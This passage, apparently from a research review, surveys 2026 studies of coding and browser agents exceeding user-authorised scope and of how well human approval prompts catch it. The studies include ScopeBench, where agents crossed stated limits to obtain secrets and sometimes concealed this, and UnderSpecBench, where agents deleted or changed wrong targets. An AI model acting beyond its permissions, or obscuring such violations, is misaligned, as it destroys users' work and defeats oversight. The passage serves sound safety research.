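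A programmer who writes "only my five local branches" wants the agent to leave the other branches alone, and has little interest in how the model arrives at that. How it does so matters when the statement is incomplete. Someone who protects the branches but forgets to mention the tags, which are permanent labels on saved work, depends on the agent to see that the same concern applies. The consent result suggests that agents may not do this reliably.

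SNARE comes closer to the missing test because its scenarios vary what the user says about permission. Some don't mention permission, while others allow or forbid the action, explicitly or by implication. The wording may appear in the prompt, a README file or a code comment. Qu and colleagues don't report the rate of overeager behaviour for each kind of scenario, but they list 26 scenarios that triggered it in at least 80% of the harness and model combinations that ran them. Of these, 3 don't mention permission, 11 allow the action and 12 forbid it.

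If the five kinds of wording were equally common and made no difference, a list of 26 would contain about five silent scenarios, ten permissive and ten prohibiting. The actual list is close to that, with 11 permissive and 12 prohibiting. This seems to suggest that agents in the worst scenarios overreach whatever the user has said, but the permissive scenarios give reason to doubt it. Taking an action the user has allowed is within scope, so a flag in those scenarios must come from some other action or from the broad rule about files. The same rule could have flagged the prohibiting scenarios even if the agent never did what the user had forbidden.

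*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents use the content of a limit. Its three agents proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs with a scope statement, and they finished more tasks correctly than without one. If the statement had only made the agents more cautious, they would have left more tasks unfinished.

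### Limits that block the goal

In scenarios from Overeager-Gen, the agent can complete the task without crossing the limit. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when the limit makes the task impossible. In each of its 30 exercises, an agent probes a web application for security flaws and has to retrieve a secret code. Each exercise has one version with no restrictions and another with a stated scope, where the agent can reach the code only by going outside that scope.

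In one exercise, the agent has an ordinary account on a support portal and must find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid changing who owns a ticket. The portal blocks direct requests for the ticket but has an internal command that would reassign it to the agent's account. The correct response is to try the permitted route and report that it does not work.

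Across eight models, agents crossed the stated limit in 13% to 66% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, although it had been overeager in only 3.9% of scenarios in Claude Code with a consent block. The tasks and harnesses differ too much to compare the two results directly, but the contrast fits the idea that agents are more likely to respect a limit when they can still finish the task. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best of the eight on the unrestricted tasks, crossed the limit in 30% of runs. Trinity Large Thinking had the lowest rate, but it solved only 12% of the exercises even without restrictions and may often have failed before it reached the limit.

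In 227 of the 1,440 restricted runs, or 16%, the agent certainly went out of scope, because it handed in the code, which it could not have obtained otherwise. A Claude model acting as judge found another 331 crossings by reading the logs. An expert reviewed 50 of the runs the judge had flagged and agreed with 36 of them, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. Caldwell and colleagues also regard their figures as an upper bound for ordinary work, where a permitted route to the goal usually exists.

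They wrote each limit in two styles, a casual message and a formal document with headings for what was in and out of scope. The formal version did not consistently reduce crossings. In 46 runs, the agent crossed the limit and obtained the code but never submitted it. A user who read only the final result of those runs would have seen a failed task and no sign that the agent had broken the rules.

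## An experiment that varies how precisely the request is worded

The consent-block experiment removed a whole statement of permission. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed requests in smaller steps to find out which missing details matter most. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting a stale branch, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each task is worded in 32 ways, while the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same.

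### Thirty-two versions of one task

The researchers based each task on a published incident, a known security flaw or the documentation of a tool. They then varied three features of the request:

- **Clarity of the action** has four levels. The clearest states exactly what to do. The vaguer ones leave out context and add cues that suggest a production system.
- **Certainty of the target** has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
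- **Blast radius** has two levels. The request places the work either somewhere contained or on a shared or production system.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 69 × 32 = 2,208 requests in total. The researchers wrote the clearest version by hand and made the other 31 by substituting phrases. They took the three features from a US standard for access control, in which permission depends on the action, the object and the environment, as well as who is asking.

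The following requests illustrate the method with invented wording. The task is to delete a temporary branch called `tmp/login-test`.

| Action | Target | Blast radius | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Precise | Small | "Delete the branch `tmp/login-test` from the practice repository." |
| Clear | Less certain | Small | "Delete the temporary login branch from the practice repository." |
| Clear | Vaguest | Small | "Delete the old one from the practice repository." |
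| Vague | Precise | Small | "Sort out `tmp/login-test` in the practice repository before we go live." |
| Clear | Precise | Large | "Delete the branch `tmp/login-test` from the repository we all deploy from." |

The scoring rules would accept the same action for all five requests, which is to delete `tmp/login-test` and nothing else. An agent that received the third request could not know this unless it asked.

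Each run took place in an isolated container, with confirmation steps switched off. The agent used real versions of light tools such as git, and imitations of heavier ones such as `kubectl`, which manages services on a cluster. Fixed rules then compared the state of the system before and after the run, read the log of actions and assigned three labels:

- **Safe success** means that the agent did what the task required, on the right object, and nothing more.
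- **Wrong target** means that it acted on some other object.
- **Over-scope** means that it did more than the task needed, by crossing into another area or using a broader or more destructive command than necessary.

Deleting every branch whose name begins with `tmp/` would count as both a wrong-target error and an over-scope error. Deleting the right branch with an option that skips the check for unmerged work could count as only an over-scope error. Every run in which the agent acted is either a safe success or has at least one of the two errors.

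Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. They ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the open-source harness OpenCode. They also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex.

### When the target is vague

Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with the most precisely worded target to 8.6% with the vaguest. The share of these runs with a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%.

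These percentages leave out the runs in which the agent held back, and agents held back more often when the target was vague. They acted on 70.9% of requests with the most precise target and 59.5% of those with the vaguest. (The paper's text labels these two rates as clarity of action, but they match its table for the target.) Multiplying each percentage by the matching rate of acting gives its share of all requests. With the most precise target, for example, 0.709 × 0.096 is about 0.07, or about 7 wrong-target runs per 100 requests.

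| Per 100 requests, approximately | Most precise target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 71 | 60 |
| Safe success | 48 | 5 |
| Wrong target | 7 | 45 |
| Over-scope | 22 | 52 |

Wrong-target and over-scope runs overlap, so the rows do not add up.

The low success rate with a vague target is partly due to the experiment's design. If four branches fit the phrase "the old one" equally well, an agent that picks one at random will be wrong 75% of the time, however capable it is. The more informative result is that agents went ahead on 60 of 100 vague requests, only slightly fewer than the 71 of 100 when they had the name.

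This result depends heavily on DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, which Ji and colleagues note carries extra weight in the combined rates. That combination acted on 82.9% of requests with the most precise target and 81.3% of those with the vaguest, while the rate for Haiku in Claude Code fell from 65.3% to 36.4%. If the other four combinations contributed equally, the published rates are consistent with DeepSeek-v4 making up about 44% of all runs. With equal weight for all five, the action rate would be 66% with the most precise target and 50% with the vaguest.

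DeepSeek-v4 also had the highest rates of safe success (36.8% of all its runs), wrong targets (31.8%) and over-scope actions (44.4%). It would have ranked first on a benchmark based only on completed tasks.

Among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed at least one boundary. This is the paper's headline figure, but the abstract omits that it covers only those runs. Of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed a boundary. Both ranges depend on the benchmark's even mix of wordings, in which only a quarter of requests give the target's full name, so a team that habitually names its targets would see fewer errors.

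Even with the most precise target, 31.4% of the runs in which the agent acted were over-scope. Most of these affected no wrong object, since 32.1% of the runs had some error and 9.6% had a wrong target, which leaves 22.5% that were only over-scope. Some of these errors may come from requests that described the action vaguely, because the average for precise targets includes all four levels of clarity about the action. Still, a precise name restricts what the agent acts on much more than how it acts.

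### Vague actions and dangerous settings

Vagueness about the action mattered less than vagueness about the target. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 50.9% with the clearest action to 29.4% with the vaguest, and the share with a wrong target rose from 31.9% to 50.4%. The figures look poor even for the clearest action because they average over all four levels of target vagueness, including wording such as "the old one". Per 100 requests, wrong-target runs rose from about 23 to 29 as the action became vaguer, compared with a rise from 7 to 45 as the target did.

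Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can infer. If a request names an abandoned branch and asks the agent to "sort it out", the agent can reasonably guess that it should delete the branch. But if the request asks for a deletion without identifying the branch, knowing the operation does little to help the agent choose one.

Blast radius made almost no difference to how agents behaved. They acted on 65.5% of requests that described a contained setting and 64.0% of those that described a shared or production one. When they acted, they acted on a wrong target in 37.3% and 37.6% of runs, respectively. They refused outright in 0.5% of runs in contained settings and 1.0% in shared or production ones.

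Acting equally often in both settings isn't always wrong, since a user who orders the restart of a named production service presumably wants it restarted. A careful agent would become more cautious when the setting is dangerous and the target is also unclear, but the published rates would partly hide this pattern because they average over clear and vague requests. The settings also differ less than they appear to, because the vaguer descriptions of the action add production-like cues at both levels of blast radius. The result is still a reason not to rely on the word "production" to make an agent check its target.

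### Single objects and shared control systems

The type of system also affected how often agents overstepped. Ji and colleagues divided the 69 tasks among nine areas of operations work. In seven of them, the correct action changes one clearly bounded object, such as a branch, a build folder or an issue in a tracker. Over-scope rates in these areas ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs.

The other two areas involve shared control systems, which the researchers call control planes. These systems route traffic, roll out new versions, set quotas or determine which alerts reach staff. The over-scope rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

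Suppose a user asks an agent to silence one known alert from a test server. The alert has a unique name, but the rules for all alerts are in one file, and the agent adds a rule that silences every alert matching "disk-full". The rule also silences the production database's alert when that database's disk fills up. The request clearly identified the alert, so a scope statement that prevented this would have to cover the method, for example "silence only this alert on this server, and don't change any rule that applies elsewhere".

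The comparison between areas is less controlled than the comparison between wordings. Each task keeps the same environment across its wordings, but tasks in different areas differ in their commands, their scoring rules and how much of the system is simulated. The paper also lists seven tasks in one place and three in another for the area with the highest rate. The 77.2% figure is therefore rough, though it is plausible on other grounds that shared systems make overreach easier.

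### Newer models and what they can see

UnderSpecBench tested small or older models, and stronger ones were available by late 2026. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but simpler test of 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a named passenger's flight reservation, but two reservations match the name. The cancellation cannot be undone. The researchers varied how the search tool reported the second reservation.

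| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search results listed a count of two reservations but showed only the first, the newest agents looked up the second every time and never cancelled either reservation. Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked separately, yet many of them still cancelled the reservation that was shown.

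The last row has a mathematical explanation. If everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, its probability of acting before asking must be the same in both cases. Improving the model can't change this. To reliably ask when two records match, the agent must either ask every time, which is tiresome when there is only one match, or have a search tool that shows both. Some of the newest models' good behavior therefore depends on how the search tool was written.

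Zhao and colleagues also tested requests that included a false claim. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a folder that contains one item. Across tasks of this type, 27 of the earlier agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the request made no claim about the contents. The rate fell to 28% when the user added a false claim such as "It is empty". Adding a true claim made the agents more willing to act. Stating the belief behind a request therefore gives the agent something to check.

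The same technique backfired when the claim was about other records. Among 18 earlier agents that saw a count of two, adding "There is only one" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%. A line in the agent's standing instructions limiting it to what the user's words authorised cut the rate across the earlier agents from 54% to 9%. That line also made them act less often when there was only one match.

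Results from operations tasks suggest that newer models still have trouble with vague targets. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents proposed an out-of-scope action. When the request named its target, the rate was 0% for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers, without specifying whose objects were meant, the rates were 31% and 75%, respectively. Each figure is based on only 32 requests, but the differences are large. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, used the newer GPT-6.1 Terra to plan tasks from the same benchmark. Even after they clarified the benchmark's terms for its environments, 40–49% of the runs that changed anything hit a wrong target.

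The newest models made no mistakes with the reservations, probably because the ambiguity was obvious. Two reservations matched the name, and nothing favoured either. In a repository or on a cluster, an agent can often find a reason to prefer one reading, such as a date or a similar name, and may mistake it for proof of what the user meant.

### When agents ask

In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness and 49.6% at the vaguest level. A larger blast radius increased how often it asked only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

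Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can ask a specific question when the request leaves out the target. It can list the branches, see that three of them fit and ask which one the user means. When the action is very vague, the agent has no such list. A dangerous setting makes a mistake more harmful without revealing any missing fact, so an agent that asks only when it lacks information will not ask just because the setting is dangerous. This is a reason for the harness to require confirmation of destructive actions even when the agent has no question.

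How often agents asked varied greatly between combinations:

| Model | Harness | Asked, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 1.7% |

When the agent took no action, a language model labelled the run as a question, a refusal, or planning or analysis only. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85. The paper also reports an "under-completion" rate for each combination, but these figures don't fit their stated definition and are best ignored.

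Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they did not test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode. They regard the tendency to ask as mainly a property of the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses and found instead that rates of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. *AM-Bench* is the better evidence on this point, because Ji and colleagues ran only two models in more than one harness.

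In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues gave agents 48 tasks in a full version and in versions where the goal, context or constraints were unclear or missing. Gaps in the goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Gaps in the constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points, as agents finished the work but broke rules that the request had left unclear or omitted.

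The agents in this experiment received no answers to their questions. To estimate the effect of answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the request was complete. On this estimate, answers would have recovered much of the unfinished work but prevented few of the violations. An agent has no reason to ask about a constraint that is missing from the request, just as it has no reason to ask about a restriction lost in context compaction.

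### Useful questions and what they cost

An agent that asked about everything would avoid guessing but be of little use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures both guessing and unnecessary questions across 11 models. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs and asked first in 56.8%. On clear tasks, between 2.6% and 17.3% of runs ended in an unnecessary question, depending on the model.

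In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and the other 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They rewarded each question by how much the answer helped the model predict what the user wanted. Let *G* be a written description of the user's true goal, *L* its length in tokens, *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the answer. The reward is

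*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)].

The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable and zero if the model does not ask. The reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, meaning that an answer raised the probability of each token of the goal by about 16% on average (*e*^0.15 ≈ 1.16). The simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed information more freely, any question would have earned the model a reward.

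The researchers tested the trained model with five agents on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. The gain was 1.4 points on the shop tasks and 5.4 points on the 50 airline tasks, where it amounts to fewer than three more successful tasks per agent. An untrained model of the same size asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate of the one agent tested with it. When the researchers forced the number of questions up, success peaked and then levelled off or fell.

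This method would need changes before it could prevent wrong deletions. The agent makes a tool call and receives the result before the trained model decides whether to ask, so the model's first chance to ask about a deletion could come after the deletion. Its reward also treats all uncertainty about the goal alike, whether a wrong guess would waste a minute or erase a colleague's work.

Two projects on programming tasks choose questions by other criteria. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) keeps only questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. Applied to the branch clean-up, this test would keep "Should I include branches on the server?", because the answer determines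 whether the clean-up covers 38 branches, and would reject "Shall I start now?"

The number of questions an agent asks is a crude measure of the effort they require from the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores each question's burden as one unit, plus up to one for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable. A clear question that only the user can answer might score 1.2, and a muddled request for information already in the conversation might score 2.5. When people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and saw a difference in effort, they picked the higher-scoring one as more tiring 75% of the time.

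Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. The limits cut the burden on users by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of their task score with unlimited questions. Confirmations required by the company's rules did not count towards the limit.

Once an agent in this experiment had used up its questions, it had to continue without asking. If it guessed wrong about a colour or size, the user might have to return the item. A limit on questions is riskier for agents that can delete things. An agent that has no questions left and doesn't know which branch the user means should leave all the branches alone and report what it could not settle.

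## Asking a person before each action

In the experiments above, the agent decided whether to ask. A confirmation step takes that decision away from the agent, but it helps only if the user refuses the actions they don't want. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Sabri calls human approval one of the least measured safeguards for agents. Anthropic published a large test of human approval in August 2026, in the announcement that made Auto mode the default in Claude Code.

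### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful. Auto mode's permission checker judged the same commands.

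The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 (89%). The checker blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that neither did.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
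| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the checker and a person, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. To add that difference, the person would have to answer every prompt in the session. The testers refused only 5.2% of the commands the checker allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked, probably because the commands it missed also looked less alarming to people.

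Letting the testers overrule the checker would have been far worse. They approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked, so only 137 dangerous commands would have been stopped. They might have been more careful if the study's prompts had included a warning from the checker.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This kind of decline is called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after answering many similar prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

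### How far the result carries over to real work

Anthropic sells the checker that scored best in this comparison, and it published the figures to justify changing the default. The announcement does not list the commands, and it gives no results from the study for harmless ones. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% does not by itself show that this one can tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The researchers also chose what counted as dangerous, and people who build a checker are likely to test it on the dangers they built it to catch.

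The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment, so they may reasonably have approved commands that they would refuse on their own laptops. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to spot than most actions that have caused real losses. Even if developers at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54% of them.

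A more serious limitation is that the testers lacked a person's main advantage over any checker, which is knowing what they meant. In the branch clean-up, a command that deletes 38 named branches looks ordinary, but the programmer could refuse it because they had five branches in mind and would recognise their colleagues' work among the names. The testers had no colleagues whose branches they could recognise. The study therefore measured how well people notice dangerous commands, and a programmer might do better at noticing that a command goes beyond their own request.

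The exact figure of 13.6% probably doesn't apply outside the study, but the result is still good evidence that a click on "approve" doesn't mean anyone has read the command.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March and 97% by the August announcement. Anthropic takes the newer figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

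The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and the user would object to 10 of the actions if they thought about them. A user who reads every prompt refuses those 10 and approves 99%. A user who reads nothing and clicks "no" 30 times at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but stops only 0.3 of the 10 on average.

To tell these users apart, someone has to know which actions were bad and count how many of them each user refused. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, and Anthropic's swapped prompt did much the same. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have grown more tired of the prompts, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. Auto mode also became available in March, so the people who still saw prompts in August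 may have been a different group.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they read some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where attention matters most.

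In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Carefully reviewing the finished code does not make up for approving actions without close review, because the code may not show that the agent deleted a database or leaked a password.

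Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Both surveys rely on self-selected respondents describing their own habits, and the true rates of inattention could well be higher.

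### Rules that stop the prompts

A person can refuse only the actions that produce a prompt, and many users have chosen to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed everything run by an interpreter such as `python` or `node`. Some Codex users at OpenAI also allowed everything run by an interpreter. If both of Anthropic's figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything without asking.

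Other users skipped the rules. About 62% had used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

Broad rules are attractive because an agent rarely runs exactly the same command twice. A rule that allows only `python test_login.py` prevents very few prompts, while one that allows every command beginning with `python` prevents most of them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that without blanket approval, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

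These rules further reduce the share of dangerous commands that confirmation stops, because the commands they cover run without a prompt. If half of an agent's dangerous commands run under a broad rule and the user refuses 13.6% of the other half, confirmation stops 6.8% of the total.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Because the paper examines only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

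Some harnesses offer to turn an approval into a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who has approved the same kind of request twenty times may just be tired of being asked. They also want users to be able to say whether a refusal covers one action or a whole approach. A programmer who refuses one command that deletes server branches probably doesn't want the agent to try a different command with the same effect.

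### People who stopped most of the overreach

Human approval did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language and gave the recipient, amount or data involved.

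The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions and completed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Most were happy to accept one out-of-scope action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the out-of-scope actions.

Several differences could explain the contrast with 13.6%. Yan's participants read descriptions of consequences instead of shell commands, and they answered only 18 prompts. More than a third of those prompts were for out-of-scope actions, so refusing was a normal part of the task. They had also just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these effects. But Yan's participants also had no real money or data at stake, so the lack of stakes is less likely to be the only reason Anthropic's testers failed.

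A second group of 35 set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted about most of the out-of-scope actions. They approved 67% of these, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of out-of-scope actions.

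Comparing 67% with 40% is not entirely fair, because the second group saw only the actions for which their own rules required confirmation. It is more revealing to compare what that group said before the task with what they approved during it. They approved 24 of the 56 actions that came up under an "ask" rule after they had said the assistant should never take them. A "never" rule would have blocked all 56. A user who is certain about a limit therefore does better to set it in advance than to rely on refusing later.

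### Fewer prompts, and prompts that look different

Research on browser warnings suggests that people can pay attention to interruptions. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, used data on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users heeded 90% of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and 75% of Chrome's.

Users did much worse with Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, clicking through 70.2% of them. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), the researchers thought users might be ignoring valid warnings, or the browser might be showing them too many invalid ones. Permission prompts for agents have the second problem in an extreme form. A browser warns about malware only when it suspects a site, but a harness that asks before every command interrupts mostly for harmless ones.

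People also get used to warnings over time. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, found that adherence to permission warnings fell substantially over three weeks, but much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different response, reduced the effect. If a harness uses the same confirmation box and the same key for running a test and for deleting a database, users who get used to approving tests are therefore more likely to overlook a warning about a deletion.

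Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to argue that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* prompts and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ prompts, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. When all 125 test actions went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and letting the rest run without review, reduced this to 42%.

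The result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and real people may start from a much lower point. If users behave like Anthropic's testers, showing fewer prompts would at best return them to the 17% catch rate seen early in a session. Results from Yan's third group also suggest that a shorter list is not enough. A model approved eight safe actions for this group and left ten for them to decide, including all seven out-of-scope ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but blocked 53.9% of the out-of-scope actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts.

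### Approving a plan and approving a command

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully because they see them before the work starts, in ordinary language, and can ask for changes. But many rejections are probably about preferences unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different library. The 39% rate is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous steps.

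Other studies find that plan review has limited benefits. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports that users' changes repaired weak plans but could make good ones worse.

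A plan also leaves out the details that caused several of the losses described earlier. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a value passed to a command. In the Windows project, "Replace the old mirror with a fresh copy" was a sensible plan, but the script handled junctions incorrectly.

Checking at intervals is a compromise between approving every action and checking only at the end. If a task has 30 steps and the agent has a 3% chance of going wrong at each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. If the first error comes at step 5, the agent builds 25 more steps on it when the user checks only at the end, but five when the user checks every ten steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places such checks to minimise the expected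 total time. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

Their model assumes that the user can find a mistake, correct it and have the agent redo the work. That works for a badly formatted spreadsheet, but a checkpoint after an irreversible deletion comes too late. For such actions, the agent has to ask for confirmation immediately before running the command, even if the user has just approved the plan.

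The content of that prompt may matter as much as its timing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that produced no such signal and remained highly confident. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which list changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people examine an action more closely when they have something concrete to look at.

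In the branch clean-up, a prompt that showed only a pattern such as "every branch older than ninety days" would give the programmer little reason to refuse. A better prompt would be "Delete 38 branches from the shared server, 7 with unmerged work, last changed by 6 people other than you". The harness can produce that text by querying the repository, without relying on the agent's description of the action.

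## Training the model to ask before acting

A harness can recognise an `rm` command and hold it for approval. But an agent in a web browser works mostly through clicks and keystrokes, and the harness can't easily distinguish a click that places an order from one that opens a menu. The model can better tell them apart because it reads the page. This is one argument for OpenAI's approach of training the model itself to recognise when an action needs the user's approval. This approach could also spare users many of the routine prompts that they approve without reading.

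OpenAI introduced the idea with Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025 and trained to ask before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator that July and kept the confirmations. It also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching.

### Fixed rules and a written policy

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a more flexible arrangement. OpenAI trains the model to follow both the company's fixed rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can write for their products. OpenAI's rules override the developer's, which override the user's.

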